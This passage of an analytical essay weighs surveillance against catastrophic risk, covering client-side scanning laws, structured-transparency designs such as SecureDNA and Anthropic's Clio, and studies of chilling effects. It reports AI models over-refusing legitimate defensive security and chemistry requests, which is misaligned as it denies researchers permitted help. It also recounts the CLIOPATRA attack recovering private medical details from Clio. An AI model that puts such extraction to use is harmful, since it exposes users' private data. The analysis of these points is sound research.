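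Abelson and colleagues objected that nobody outside could check what was on the list of illegal images. Outsiders cannot inspect the images, and a phone's owner sees only encrypted hashes. Levy and Robinson proposed that several child-protection groups in different countries should have to agree on every entry, and that cryptographic proofs should let anyone verify that every phone had the same list. These measures would make it much harder to add entries secretly, but they would not stop a parliament from openly ordering a longer list, which is the easier way for a democracy to expand the system.

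The two sides also disagreed about attackers. The researchers warned that hostile states, criminals or a violent partner could exploit a scanner on every phone, and that anyone with the scanner could study how to fool it. Levy and Robinson relied on several hashes, thresholds and human moderators to deal with errors and tricks. They conceded that more research was needed but said they had found no reason safe designs were impossible. A fair reply is that Apple's engineers had tried very skillfully to build one and Apple had given up.

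Levy and Robinson's most useful contribution was to separate child abuse into distinct problems. Sharing known images, grooming and livestreamed abuse each call for different measures, some of which need no report to anyone. For grooming, they suggested software on the child's phone that could recognise worrying conversations. Anderson replied in *Chat Control or Child Protection?* (2022) that using software to judge text would produce far too many false alarms, and that local police and social workers can do more for children at risk.

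A case Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* in August 2022 supports Anderson's worry about software that makes judgements. A father in San Francisco had photographed his small son's swollen groin for a doctor. The picture was new, so it was on no list, but Google's software flagged it. Google closed the father's account and refused to restore it even after the police had investigated and cleared him, so human review did not correct the error.

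### "Chat control" in the European Union

The European Commission proposed a much broader scheme on 11 May 2022, which opponents call "chat control". It would have let authorities order a messaging service to search for known abuse images, new ones, and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child in order to abuse them. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the draft covered end-to-end encrypted messages through client-side scanning, which the European Parliament rejected, as did the member states after years of negotiation.

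Parliament settled its position in November 2023. The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, settled theirs in November 2025. Their version removed compulsory detection and would permanently allow companies to scan voluntarily. Since then, the dispute has been about whether companies may scan everyone's unencrypted messages or only those of suspects.

| Position | Whose messages | What for | Compulsory? | End-to-end encrypted messages |
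|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, 2022 | All users of a service that receives an order | Known images, new images, grooming | Yes | Included |
| Parliament, late 2026 | Specific users, with a judge's approval | Known images | Yes | Excluded |
| Council, late 2026 | All users of services that choose to scan | Disputed among member states | No | Provisionally excluded, but now in doubt |
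| Temporary law, until April 2028 | All users of services that choose to scan | Abuse images and grooming | No | Excluded |

The temporary law, first introduced in 2021, exists because European privacy rules otherwise protect the confidentiality of messages. Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228 on 26 March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports that Europol's director had expressed grave concern about the effect on criminal investigations. The exemption expired on 3 April, but Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the next day that they would keep scanning, Agence Europe reported.

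Parliament voted again on 9 July. More members voted to reject the revived law (314) than to keep it (276), but rejection at that stage required 360 votes, as CADE Project's *European Parliament supports narrower ePrivacy derogation for detecting child sexual abuse* explains. Amendments also needed 360 votes, and the one excluding end-to-end encrypted messages passed. The member states completed their approval on 23 July. France agreed so that reports could resume, but complained in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) that the exclusion's wording was "very broad".

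The preamble to the temporary law, printed in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), acknowledges that even voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users, and says that scanning software should not be able to work out the substance of a conversation. Software that compares images with a list can meet that condition, but it is much harder to see how software could recognise grooming without working out what people are saying.

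Talks on the permanent law have stalled over this question. By the end of June, negotiators had compromised on almost everything except detection (Tar, *No final deal on EU child abuse draft law*, 2026). At least nine countries want to let companies look for known images, new images and grooming, while some would allow known images only, according to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November summarised in the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026).

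The protection of encrypted messages had seemed settled but became uncertain again in early December. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports a leaked proposal by Ireland, which chairs the Council, to drop the explicit exclusion of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association says this could permit client-side scanning. The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the final round of talks is due on 8 December. O’Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*, reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, wants a deal without delay. Breyer (2026), a campaigner and former member of the European Parliament, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have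 signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning. If the talks fail, the temporary law continues until 3 April 2028.

Bostrom warned that a surveillance system would need years of political argument before anyone could build it. The EU has argued for four and a half years about scanning private messages to detect a crime that almost everybody abhors, and it has not yet agreed on a permanent law.

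### Britain and Strasbourg

Britain went further, at least in law. Section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, require a service to use "accredited technology" to find child abuse material in private messages as well as public posts. For terrorist content, the power covers only public posts. Signal said it would leave Britain rather than weaken its encryption, and WhatsApp said it would rather be blocked than weaken its own. In September 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom could use the power only where scanning was technically feasible and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. Parliament kept the power in the Act. Ofcom began consulting on the standards in December 2024 and had not ordered any company to scan by the end of 2025.

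A separate British law lets the government give companies orders that they are forbidden to disclose. In February 2025 *The Washington Post* revealed that the government had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud data, which Apple could not discuss publicly. Apple then withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from British customers.

In February 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Podchasov v. Russia* that a legal duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages violated the right to private life. Russia's security service had ordered Telegram to help decrypt the chats of several terrorism suspects, and Telegram said it could not do this without weakening encryption for everyone. The court found the duty disproportionate for that reason.

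Opponents of client-side scanning often cite *Podchasov*, but the court did not rule on scanning in that case. A government could argue that a scanner leaves encryption intact and affects only people whose files match. The court also held in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) that bulk interception can be lawful if strong safeguards apply at every stage. Its reasoning in *Podchasov* would still count against a scanner on every phone, because it objected to exposing all users to reach a few.

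### No list of future plots

Matching known images works well because the software only has to check whether a picture is on the list. Apple measured an error rate of three in 100 million, nearly 17,000 times lower than the 0.05 per cent rate at which Anthropic's classifiers flag queries about chemical and biological weapons.

A plan to release a pathogen isn't on any list of known material. A scanner could match copies of a known weapons manual, but a language model gives different text to two people who ask the same question. The scanner would have to judge meaning and intention, which would again produce false alarms about chemists and biologists.

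DNA screening can use much the same technique, but a new or heavily altered pathogen might not match anything. Child protection already faces this problem. According to CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection*, the Commission says that reports of newly created abuse images have increased more than 200-fold in three years, partly because of AI. Companies that search only for known images miss these, which is a serious argument for the wider search that nine countries want. Matching known images produces the fewest errors, but it covers a shrinking part of the problem.

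### Who controls the list?

Levy and Robinson's safeguard depends on charities in several countries that can compare their lists. A list of signs that someone is preparing a mass killing would probably come from intelligence agencies, which seldom show each other everything they have. Publishing it would be dangerous, as it would be for a list of black balls. Outside auditors could check the list in confidence, but the public would have to trust them, and phone owners could not verify what their phones were scanning for.

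Britain's order to Apple suggests that a government could require a company to add an entry to the list its phones scan for and forbid it to mention the change. Proofs that every phone has the same list would expose a change aimed at one person, but they would not reveal that an entry on everybody's list concerned a protest movement.

### Pressure to widen the search

The history gives some support to the fear that a scanner will acquire new purposes. The Commission's first draft covered grooming as well as known images, Britain put terrorist content in the same section as child abuse, and the Council wants to make a temporary exemption permanent. The companies that kept scanning in April 2026 also showed that a running system may outlast its legal basis.

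But most of the wider proposals have failed so far. Apple withdrew its proposal, majorities in both Parliament and the Council opposed the Commission's plan for encrypted messages, and the July 2026 law explicitly excludes those messages. Critics correctly predicted that scanning in one place would lead to proposals for more, but such proposals have become law less easily than they expected, at least in democracies where companies and voters learn of them in time to oppose them.

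### Larger stakes

Supporters of surveillance to prevent catastrophes can fairly say that child abuse, terrible as it is, does not threaten to kill millions of people at once. Suppose that scanning everyone's messages had a one in a thousand chance of preventing an attack that would kill 20 million people. Scanning would then save an expected 20,000 lives, enough to justify harms that people might refuse to accept for a smaller purpose.

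The calculation depends entirely on the one-in-a-thousand figure, for which nobody has evidence. Larger stakes increase the expected benefit of a scanner that has any chance of success, but they don't make success more likely. They also strengthen the case for every other precaution, and if compulsory DNA screening or better ventilation removes much of the danger first, the scanner has less left to prevent.

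Child abuse is also common enough that companies and police learn from thousands of cases which alarms were right. A scanner for pandemic plots might run for ten years without finding one, and its operators would not know whether there had been no plots or it had missed them. They could plant test cases, but whoever wrote the tests would have to guess how a real plotter would behave.

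## Can monitoring be designed so that the watchers learn little?

Apple's abandoned phone scanner would have kept the company from learning anything about users with fewer matches than a set threshold. Some researchers think a similar approach could make monitoring for catastrophic plots acceptable. They call the goal structured transparency, which means arranging information flows so that each recipient learns only what an agreed purpose requires.

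Secret ballots have long let the public learn the result of an election without learning how anyone voted. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses a letter to explain five requirements for this kind of arrangement. The envelope stops the postal service from reading the letter (input privacy), and the writer leaves out anything the recipient shouldn't be able to work out (output privacy). A signature shows who wrote it (input verification), and a wax seal shows that nobody has altered it (output verification). Flow governance is control over who may change the arrangement, like a safe whose combination only the recipient knows.

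Ordinary monitoring rarely meets these requirements. A video that shows whether a suspect was in a shop also shows everyone else who was there, and whoever receives it can copy it. Appointing an overseer means that one more person sees everything that was recorded.

Ben Garfinkel, who co-wrote the paper, had already made the optimistic case in his 2018 talk. A police officer who suspects that a bag contains a bomb can open it and see everything inside, or leave it closed and learn nothing. A bomb-sniffing dog can tell the officer whether there is a bomb without revealing the other contents, and the owner can hear whether it barked. Garfinkel thinks software could often do the same by examining data first, so that people see only what it flags. Software can also keep a reliable log, and an auditor can check one program more easily than thousands of analysts. Nor would software search data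 for personal reasons, as some NSA staff apparently did when they looked up partners and former partners, often enough for the practice to be named LOVEINT.

### Drexler's sealed system

The engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed the name "structured transparency", describes the possible parts of such a system in *Security without Dystopia*:

- Redaction removes names until someone has permission to restore them.
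- A query budget limits how many searches investigators can make, and filters block the wrong kinds of search.
- Time windows open recent records during an active threat and seal old ones.
- AI looks for patterns in raw data inside a secure system and sends out only its findings.
- Several parties must use their keys together to approve a sensitive step, and overseers can withdraw permission.

Drexler sketches how these parts could work together to detect hijackings, bombings or bioterrorism. Suppose a hypothetical country of 60 million people used his design to look for anyone preparing a pathogen.

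1. AI systems inside the sealed boundary examine everyone's chats, DNA orders and laboratory purchases.
2. They can follow any clue but may report only signs of a specific threat. In one year they report 60 numbered cases, without names.
3. Investigators may ask only about those cases, for example whether the person in case 17 works at a licensed laboratory.
4. They have 20 questions per case, or 1,200 in all.
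5. Five cases produce substantial evidence, so the key holders unlock more records. Drexler compares this step to a subpoena.
6. The police receive the relevant information about those five people.

Investigators would learn something about one person in a million and a lot about five people. Combining chats with purchases makes alarms much more accurate, and this design would not require any official to hold the combined records. The query budget would prevent a corrupt official from searching the whole population. But 1,200 queries would be enough to harass a few dozen opponents, so the filters and keys would have to prevent that.

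### What the tools guarantee

Secret sharing splits a key among several holders. Suppose the key is 7 and any three of five institutions should be able to rebuild it. Someone chooses a curve that starts at 7, such as 7 + 2x + 3x², and gives the institutions its values at x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. The first three institutions can work backwards to the key. The gaps between their shares are 11 and 17, so the gap grows by 6 each time, the gap before the first share was 5, and the key is 12 − 5 = 7. The first two institutions can work out only that the key is the third share minus 33, and they don't know the third share. Real systems use huge numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares rule out no key.

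Unlocking the data takes three institutions, and the others can still do it if two refuse or lose their shares. The mathematics can't prevent three of them from colluding, or a government from ordering three to cooperate. In this simple version, whoever chose the curve used to make the shares also knows the key.

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Garfinkel gives the example of identifying a robber whose phone was near several banks. Police used to collect tens of thousands of people's phone records and look for repeats, but a 2014 paper showed how to extract only the names that appear in every set. He believes Estonia has used a similar method to find mismatches in companies' tax records without collecting the records. The technique can't verify that the data are accurate, and it could just as easily identify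 people who were near three protests.

Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics, which limits what anyone can infer about one person. This makes it useful for public health research, but it can't help find a plotter.

Trusted hardware is a sealed part of a chip that keeps data hidden from the machine's owner. The chip also signs a statement identifying the program it is running, which users can check before sending any data. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a system in which even the server's operator can't read prompts or answers, if users run or inspect some of the surrounding software themselves. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

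*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) concludes that trusted hardware is currently the only practical way to protect the data a large language model processes. Anthropic has likewise judged that homomorphic encryption is not mature enough for models of this size. Drexler's AI would have to understand ordinary language, so for now its privacy would depend more on trusting a chip maker than on mathematical guarantees.

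A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a customer could prove she is old enough to enter a bar without showing her date of birth. Garfinkel cites Joshua Kroll's 2016 work on using such proofs to hold officials to secret rules. An agency could prove that it still follows the procedure the public approved, and that the procedure has certain fairness properties, without publishing details that would help people evade it. The proof would not show that the procedure was wise or that the data were accurate.

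### DNA screening that keeps orders secret

SecureDNA, a free system that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022, uses some of these techniques to screen DNA orders. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

1. The DNA company's computer cuts an order into short pieces and disguises each one with a random number.
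2. It sends the disguised pieces to separate key servers, each of which holds a share of a secret key. In the published example any three of five servers can apply the key without seeing the DNA or putting the key together.
3. The company's computer removes the disguise, leaving a scrambled code for each piece.
4. A database compares these codes with the codes of known hazards and returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied".

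The key servers get no information about the order. The database gets the order's length, any hazards it matches, and possibly whether two customers ordered the same piece. The list of hazards also stays secret, which makes the screening harder to evade. Without a secret key, someone could discover the list by having a computer try every possible short piece. To prevent the same kind of guessing through the key servers, they limit how many pieces anyone can submit.

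Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on more than 67 million base pairs (the units of DNA) from orders in the United States, Europe and China. It flagged 0.91 per cent of the sequences and refused 0.41 per cent, and every refused gene was closely related to a listed hazard. The customers were presumably legitimate researchers, so these were all false alarms in a search for plotters. SecureDNA's remedy is to give laboratories that work with dangerous organisms a digital permit, which a biosafety officer approves. The developers estimate that the hardware to screen the whole world's orders for five years would cost about $50,000. They also expect AI-designed proteins to gradually undermine this kind of screening.

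*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025), an outside review, found that the database and key servers did not identify whom they were communicating with. In some circumstances an attacker could have used this weakness to get around the limits that protect the hazard list. The review did not break the cryptography, and the developers have since fixed the weakness. The foundation remains the single root of trust, because it generates the key, issues the certificates and distributes the software. Sherman and colleagues also learned that SecureDNA's security depends partly on watching for unusual behaviour, which its public description did not mention.

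### Summarising chats without reading them

Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use Claude, analyses ordinary conversations, where there is no list to match against. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). Software then groups similar summaries and discards groups that come from too few accounts. A model describes each remaining group, and a final check removes any description that contains private information. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, and an audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final descriptions.

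These protections depend on the models' judgement and carry no formal guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio using invented medical chats and recovered private medical details in up to 65 per cent of cases. The success rate fell as the number of chats grew. Anthropic acknowledged the risk. Imperial College London audited the tool's privacy for Anthropic and could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider this kind of attacker.

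Clio's more basic limitation for preventing catastrophes is that it finds patterns across many conversations and, according to Tamkin and colleagues, is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. To enforce its rules with Clio, Anthropic has to switch off two of the tool's privacy protections, the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and let a few authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. This helped the company ban a network of automated spam accounts.

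### When the provider can't see the prompts

Privacy techniques can also keep AI companies from reading the conversations they now check for misuse. In private inference, a model answers a prompt that its provider can't read. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a product meant to hide prompts and answers even from Cohere, and *Private AI* (Sun and Guzzo, 2026) describes a similar system at TikTok. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that OpenAI has said it plans encryption that would make ChatGPT conversations "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI". If OpenAI had offered this in 2025 without any built-in monitoring, its staff could not have reviewed the Tumbler Ridge conversations.

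*FuseFSS* (2026), a paper on making private inference more efficient, acknowledges that it may complicate monitoring. It suggests checking who can use a model, limiting how much they use it, and auditing answers when the system reveals them. A provider could also run its misuse classifier inside the sealed hardware and release only its alerts. Users would then have more privacy than they have now, though less than with end-to-end encryption, and they would have to trust whoever wrote the classifier. If a government required such a classifier, the dispute over client-side scanning would probably start again.

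### Provably beneficial surveillance

In 2023 Nielsen asked whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He finds it encouraging that past surveillance systems had little outside oversight and seldom divided the work among people with different motives, because this leaves obvious improvements to try. He also points out that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet seems to have done little harm. This is weak reassurance about governments because, as he says, Apple has no power of life and death over him.

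In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) wants technology or the laws of nature to enforce these protections, because a trusted authority is a single point of failure. He says this isn't possible "with current understanding", but he wants people to work on it anyway because societies are already sliding into surveillance after each crisis, often through systems designed by the police or other powerful bodies.

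### Who decides what counts as a threat?

Cryptography can enforce a rule, but people have to choose it. Trask and colleagues call their tools "morally agnostic" and warn that a flow of information may be ideal only for the people who designed it. If a government replaced "preparing a pathogen" with "organising an illegal strike" in Drexler's sketch, the system would work as before, exposing the strike's organisers while protecting most citizens' privacy. The people who define "threat" would hold most of the power, and splitting the key among five institutions helps only if some of them are willing to refuse.

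Mistakes would also be hard to find. Drexler wants the AI to report its findings without revealing all the clues behind them, which protects bystanders but would make it difficult for a suspect to challenge an accusation. Anthropic had a mild version of this problem when it let three outside research groups study roughly 250,000 conversations through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Badly worded questions sometimes produced misleading categories, and Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) explains that such errors are hard to catch because no one can read the conversations. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a sealed system ran the approved software, but not that the software judged a person correctly.

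An alarm is useful only if someone eventually examines the person it flags. In the earlier example of a billion users and 100 plotters, software could carry out the first two reviews without anyone seeing the data, but people would still have to examine about 10,000 innocent users to find 94 plotters. The other 999,990,000 innocent users would keep their privacy, which is a gain over letting staff read whatever they like.

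Nobody has shown that such a system works for a whole country's communications. SecureDNA checks short sequences against a list, which is much easier than judging what people intend, and Clio misses rare cases. Drexler himself says that complexity, reliability and trust become bigger problems as systems grow. A sealed store of everyone's chats and purchases would also be a major target for foreign intelligence services. SecureDNA's reviewers relied partly on its published source code to understand how it worked, and a security agency would be reluctant to publish its own.

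## Does being watched change what people say, search for and study?

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful behaviour because they are, or think they are, being watched. People who know about a monitoring system might become more careful even if it is designed so that investigators learn almost nothing about ordinary people, because people respond to what they believe the system does.

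A system for preventing mass killings is meant to deter some people, but it does harm when it also deters lawful behaviour, such as a student looking up nerve agents for an essay. In the earlier example of a billion users and 100 plotters, if monitoring discouraged one user in a thousand from asking a lawful question, a million people would leave a question unasked, while at most 100 plotters would be deterred. Deterring one plotter might be worth more than a million unasked questions, but nobody can make that comparison without some idea of how many questions go unasked.

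Whether being watched changes behaviour is hard to find out, because there is no record of what people decided not to do. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) recounts that in February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance, partly because it found the claimed harm too speculative. Four months later, the Snowden disclosures gave researchers an event whose effects they could measure.

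### Wikipedia articles about terrorism

Jonathon Penney counted the monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles covered terrorism-related topics that the US Department of Homeland Security tracked on social media. Average monthly views were 19 per cent lower after June 2013 than before.

Penney then fitted a line to the monthly totals, allowing it to drop suddenly in June 2013 and to change slope afterwards. He left out the article on Hamas, which drew more than 1.2 million views during the Gaza war of July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. Views of the other 47 articles fell immediately by just under 25 per cent. Their monthly total had been rising by about 41,000 views each month before June 2013, and afterwards it fell by about 26,000 each month.

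But views of the whole English Wikipedia also fell by about 15 per cent in June 2013, which leaves roughly 10 percentage points that surveillance might account for. As a further check, Penney compared articles that should not worry anybody with the 30 terrorism articles that a panel of online raters had found most sensitive.

| Articles | Sudden fall in views, June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 30 most sensitive terrorism articles | 26% (25% after a statistical correction) |
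| 23 articles on domestic security, mostly government agencies | 19% (7% after the same correction) |
| 34 articles on infrastructure, such as bridges | 2% |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

The correction accounts for the tendency of one month's traffic to resemble the last. Penney describes the uncorrected 19 per cent fall as statistically insignificant, but its p-value in the study's appendix is 0.01, which most researchers would call significant. The fall becomes insignificant only after the correction. Depending on the comparison, surveillance might explain between 7 points (26 − 19) and 24 points (26 − 2) of the uncorrected fall. Penney's estimate of 10 or 11 points is a reasonable middle figure.

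The Boston Marathon bombing of 15 April 2013 probably raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, so some of the later fall may instead have been interest returning to normal. The evidence that the effect lasted is also fragile. The change in the trend is not statistically significant when the Hamas article is included, and the data end 14 months after the disclosures. Penney also could not tell whether readers had found the same information elsewhere.

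### Google searches in eleven countries

For *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker collected Google's figures on the popularity of 282 search terms in the United States and its ten largest trading partners during 2013. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for, among other things, how likely it was to get them into trouble with the US government.

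After the disclosures of 6 June 2013, searches for terms rated more likely than average to get someone into trouble with the government fell by roughly 10 per cent. The fall was larger in the United States than abroad. Searches for terms that might cause trouble with a friend also fell abroad, but not in the United States. Marthews and Tucker repeated the analysis on data from 2012, as if the disclosures had happened that June, and found no effect. The American result also held when they used only the five weeks on either side of the real date, and when they controlled for the amount of news coverage.

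The ratings were a crude measure. The average was only 1.55 out of 5, so "antiviral", at 1.65, counted as a high-trouble term along with "pipe bomb", at 4. Google publishes an index of relative popularity, not search counts, so nobody can say how many searches people gave up.

The statistician Thomas Lumley discussed an early version of the paper in *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014). He thought the drop in searches was small but real, and that the United States presumably had too few terrorists to account for it, so almost all the people who stopped searching were law-abiding. But searches for merely embarrassing terms had fallen by a similar amount. Lumley concluded that either "people are worried about the NSA seeing their searches for porn" or something else was going on.

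The 2015 version partly answers this, since in the United States only searches for terms that might get someone in trouble with the government fell significantly. However, Lumley described a change only in the United States, while the 2015 version reports one in other countries too. Because the result changed this much between drafts, it is better evidence that some chilling effect occurred than of exactly how large it was or where it occurred.

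### Did the public soon lose interest?

The main sceptical study is Sören Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, which used data from Microsoft's Bing search engine and other sources to follow American web users for 30 weeks after the disclosures. In the first week, the share of Bing users who searched for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points. By comparison, when Prince George was born that July, more than 2 per cent searched for the royal baby on a single day.

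The number of people reading Wikipedia's article on privacy rose by 23 per cent but returned to its old level by the second week. Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website, gained at most 15,000 American users. Facebook reported that people trusted it less but used it just as often.

Preibusch examined whether people had become more interested in privacy or done more to protect it, while Penney's study and Marthews and Tucker's examined whether people avoided sensitive topics. Avoiding a topic takes no effort or technical skill, and Preibusch's figures would not include someone who quietly stopped reading about terrorism, so both findings could easily be true. His results still count against lasting public fear, because frightened people would probably have kept looking for protection.

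Penney also cites an experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert in which the risk of having embarrassing behaviour exposed online did not make people behave more conventionally. However, exposure to other internet users isn't the same as monitoring by a government.

### Experiments and surveys

Experiments avoid confounding from other events in June 2013 because the researcher chooses who is reminded of surveillance. For *Under Surveillance* (2016), the communication scholar Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes against Islamic State in Iraq, and subtly reminded some of them that the government monitors the internet. She then asked how willing they would be to give an opinion about the airstrikes.

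According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, the effect of surveillance depended on what people thought of it. Those who supported it became more willing to speak when they believed most people agreed with them and less willing when they believed they were in the minority. People who merely tolerated surveillance showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. These two groups made up most of the participants.

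The reminder seems to have produced conformity more than silence, so a count of how many people spoke could miss its effect. The main weakness is that Stoycheff measured what people said they would do about one invented post. *Privacy and the Panopticon* (2019), a follow-up by Stoycheff and her colleagues, found that reminders of surveillance reduced people's stated intentions both to break the law online and to take part in politics. This suggests that a government may find it difficult to deter crime through surveillance without also discouraging political participation.

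Surveys are cheaper to run but less reliable. In a November 2013 survey by the writers' organisation PEN, 28 per cent of the American writers who replied said they had cut back on or avoided social media because of the Snowden disclosures, and 16 per cent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a particular topic. Writers who were angry about surveillance may have been more likely to reply.

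A 2007 survey of Muslim Americans, by contrast, seems to suggest that being watched changes little. Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* reports that 70.7 per cent of respondents believed the government was monitoring them, yet 89.1 per cent said they had not changed what they did online. People may be hard to intimidate, but someone who suspects that the government is listening also has an obvious reason to tell a stranger that they have nothing to hide.

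### People with reason to think they were targets

The chill appears to be much stronger among people who expect the state to take an interest in them personally. For a 2008 study in the journal *Qualitative Sociology*, Amory Starr and colleagues interviewed members of 71 American social justice organisations, many of which had experienced police surveillance or infiltration. Activists described losing members, keeping fewer written records, and spending time on security instead of recruiting. Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union interviewed 46 journalists for *With Liberty to Monitor All* (2014). Many said officials had become more afraid to talk to them, even about matters that weren't secret.

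These accounts come from people who had reason to complain, and neither study had a comparison group. They are still useful because they describe losses that page views can't capture, such as when a source doesn't call a journalist and the public never learns what the source would have said.

In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), Marthews and Tucker discuss why being singled out might matter so much. A driver may panic on seeing a parked police car but hardly think about the NSA, because the police car suggests that someone is interested in them in particular. Marthews and Tucker accept this reasoning but argue that the studies after 2013 still show that general surveillance has a meaningful effect.

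### The long shadow of the Stasi

The best evidence on long-term effects comes from East Germany, where the Stasi kept files on a little over a third of the population, according to Marthews and Tucker. Some counties had many more informers per head than others, partly because each of the Stasi's regional offices recruited in its own way. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), the economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch studied the effects by comparing otherwise similar neighbouring counties on either side of a regional border.

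In the parts of East Germany where the Stasi had more informers, people trusted each other and public institutions less after reunification. They also had lower incomes and were more likely to be unemployed and less likely to be self-employed. The Stasi had stopped operating by early 1990, but the damage lasted many years longer.

The comparison depends on the neighbouring counties being alike in every other way that matters, which nobody can fully check. It also measures the effect of having more informers rather than fewer, since every county had some. Stasi informers were colleagues, friends and sometimes spouses. Software that reads chats doesn't require anybody to betray a neighbour, so there is less reason to expect it to destroy trust between people, though it might still reduce trust in companies and the state.

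### Do people hold back from chatbots?

There seems to be no published experiment comparing what chatbot users write after being told that a company may report them to the police with what other users write. Related research suggests that people worry about the privacy of their chats but disclose a great deal anyway.

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed people about hypothetical situations and found that more than 80 per cent considered chat data sensitive. They rated it more sensitive than email but less sensitive than a phone call. In an experiment with 188 people, *Disclose with Care* (2026) confirmed that people tend to reveal too much when a chatbot interviews them on a sensitive topic. Participants disclosed less identifying information when they could use an AI tool to edit their transcripts at the end. This suggests that people hold back when they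 are reminded, at the right moment, of what they have said.

The way a chatbot talks also affects how much people tell it. In the interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed to understand them, and one described confiding in it about grief. Some had set limits for themselves, and a few avoided voice conversations because they feared they would get absorbed and give away too much.

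People may also mind software less than a human listener. Some participants in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) said they felt less social pressure because no person was listening. That supports Garfinkel's hope that software could examine data more gently than police officers. But these participants had no reason to think the bot would report them, and a user who knows that OpenAI sometimes calls the police might feel differently.

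If people forget about monitoring, it will suppress little conversation, but it won't deter many plotters either. Both effects depend on people being aware of it, though plotters probably think about it much more than other people do, since they have more to hide.

### Researchers and misuse filters

Scientists and security professionals face a more concrete loss when a filter refuses to answer them. At the error rates Anthropic's older classifiers showed on chemistry questions, a chemist who asked 20 questions a day would be wrongly refused about once every three days if the questions resembled the easier set (20 × 0.015 = 0.3 a day) and about five times a day if they resembled the harder set. These figures are probably too high for current models, because Anthropic's newer system flags far less traffic overall.

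*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) tested language models on 2,390 real requests from an American student competition in which teams defend computer networks. The models refused requests containing alarming security terms 2.7 times as often as neutrally worded requests with the same meaning. They refused nearly 44 per cent of requests for help making a system harder to attack. Telling the models that the user had permission to do the work made refusals more common.

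Most of these users lose only time, because they can rephrase the question, look up the answer or switch to an open-weight model that is a few months behind. This limits the harm, but the filter has also pushed some of its most legitimate users to places where nobody monitors anything. The harm will grow if research comes to depend on the best models.

Companies can also exempt users they have checked. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme OpenAI opened in February 2026, security professionals who verify their identity get help that the company would otherwise restrict. Large laboratories can do this easily, but students, independent researchers and people in poorer countries may find it harder to prove who they are.

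Refusals are visible, but nobody appears to have measured how many researchers never ask because they fear being banned or put on a list. OpenAI's plan to make ChatGPT more cautious with people whose recent chats contain warning signs adds a reason to worry, since a virologist might reasonably wonder whether today's work will affect the answers she gets next week.

The nearest precedent is American regulation of dangerous pathogens. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress required laboratories that held such pathogens to register and put their staff through security checks. Beatrice Dias and colleagues examined the consequences in a 2010 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. More scientists published on anthrax and Ebola than before, because the government was also spending much more on biodefence. But each paper took two to five times as much research funding, and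 scientists left the field faster than they left a comparison field that the rules didn't cover.

Some of the higher cost per paper may have come from the large increase in funding, since each added dollar often produces fewer papers. Even so, the result suggests that security rules can make protective research slower and more expensive even as the number of publications rises. A government that judged the effect of AI filters by counting biology papers could easily miss this damage.

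### How far does this apply to constant monitoring?

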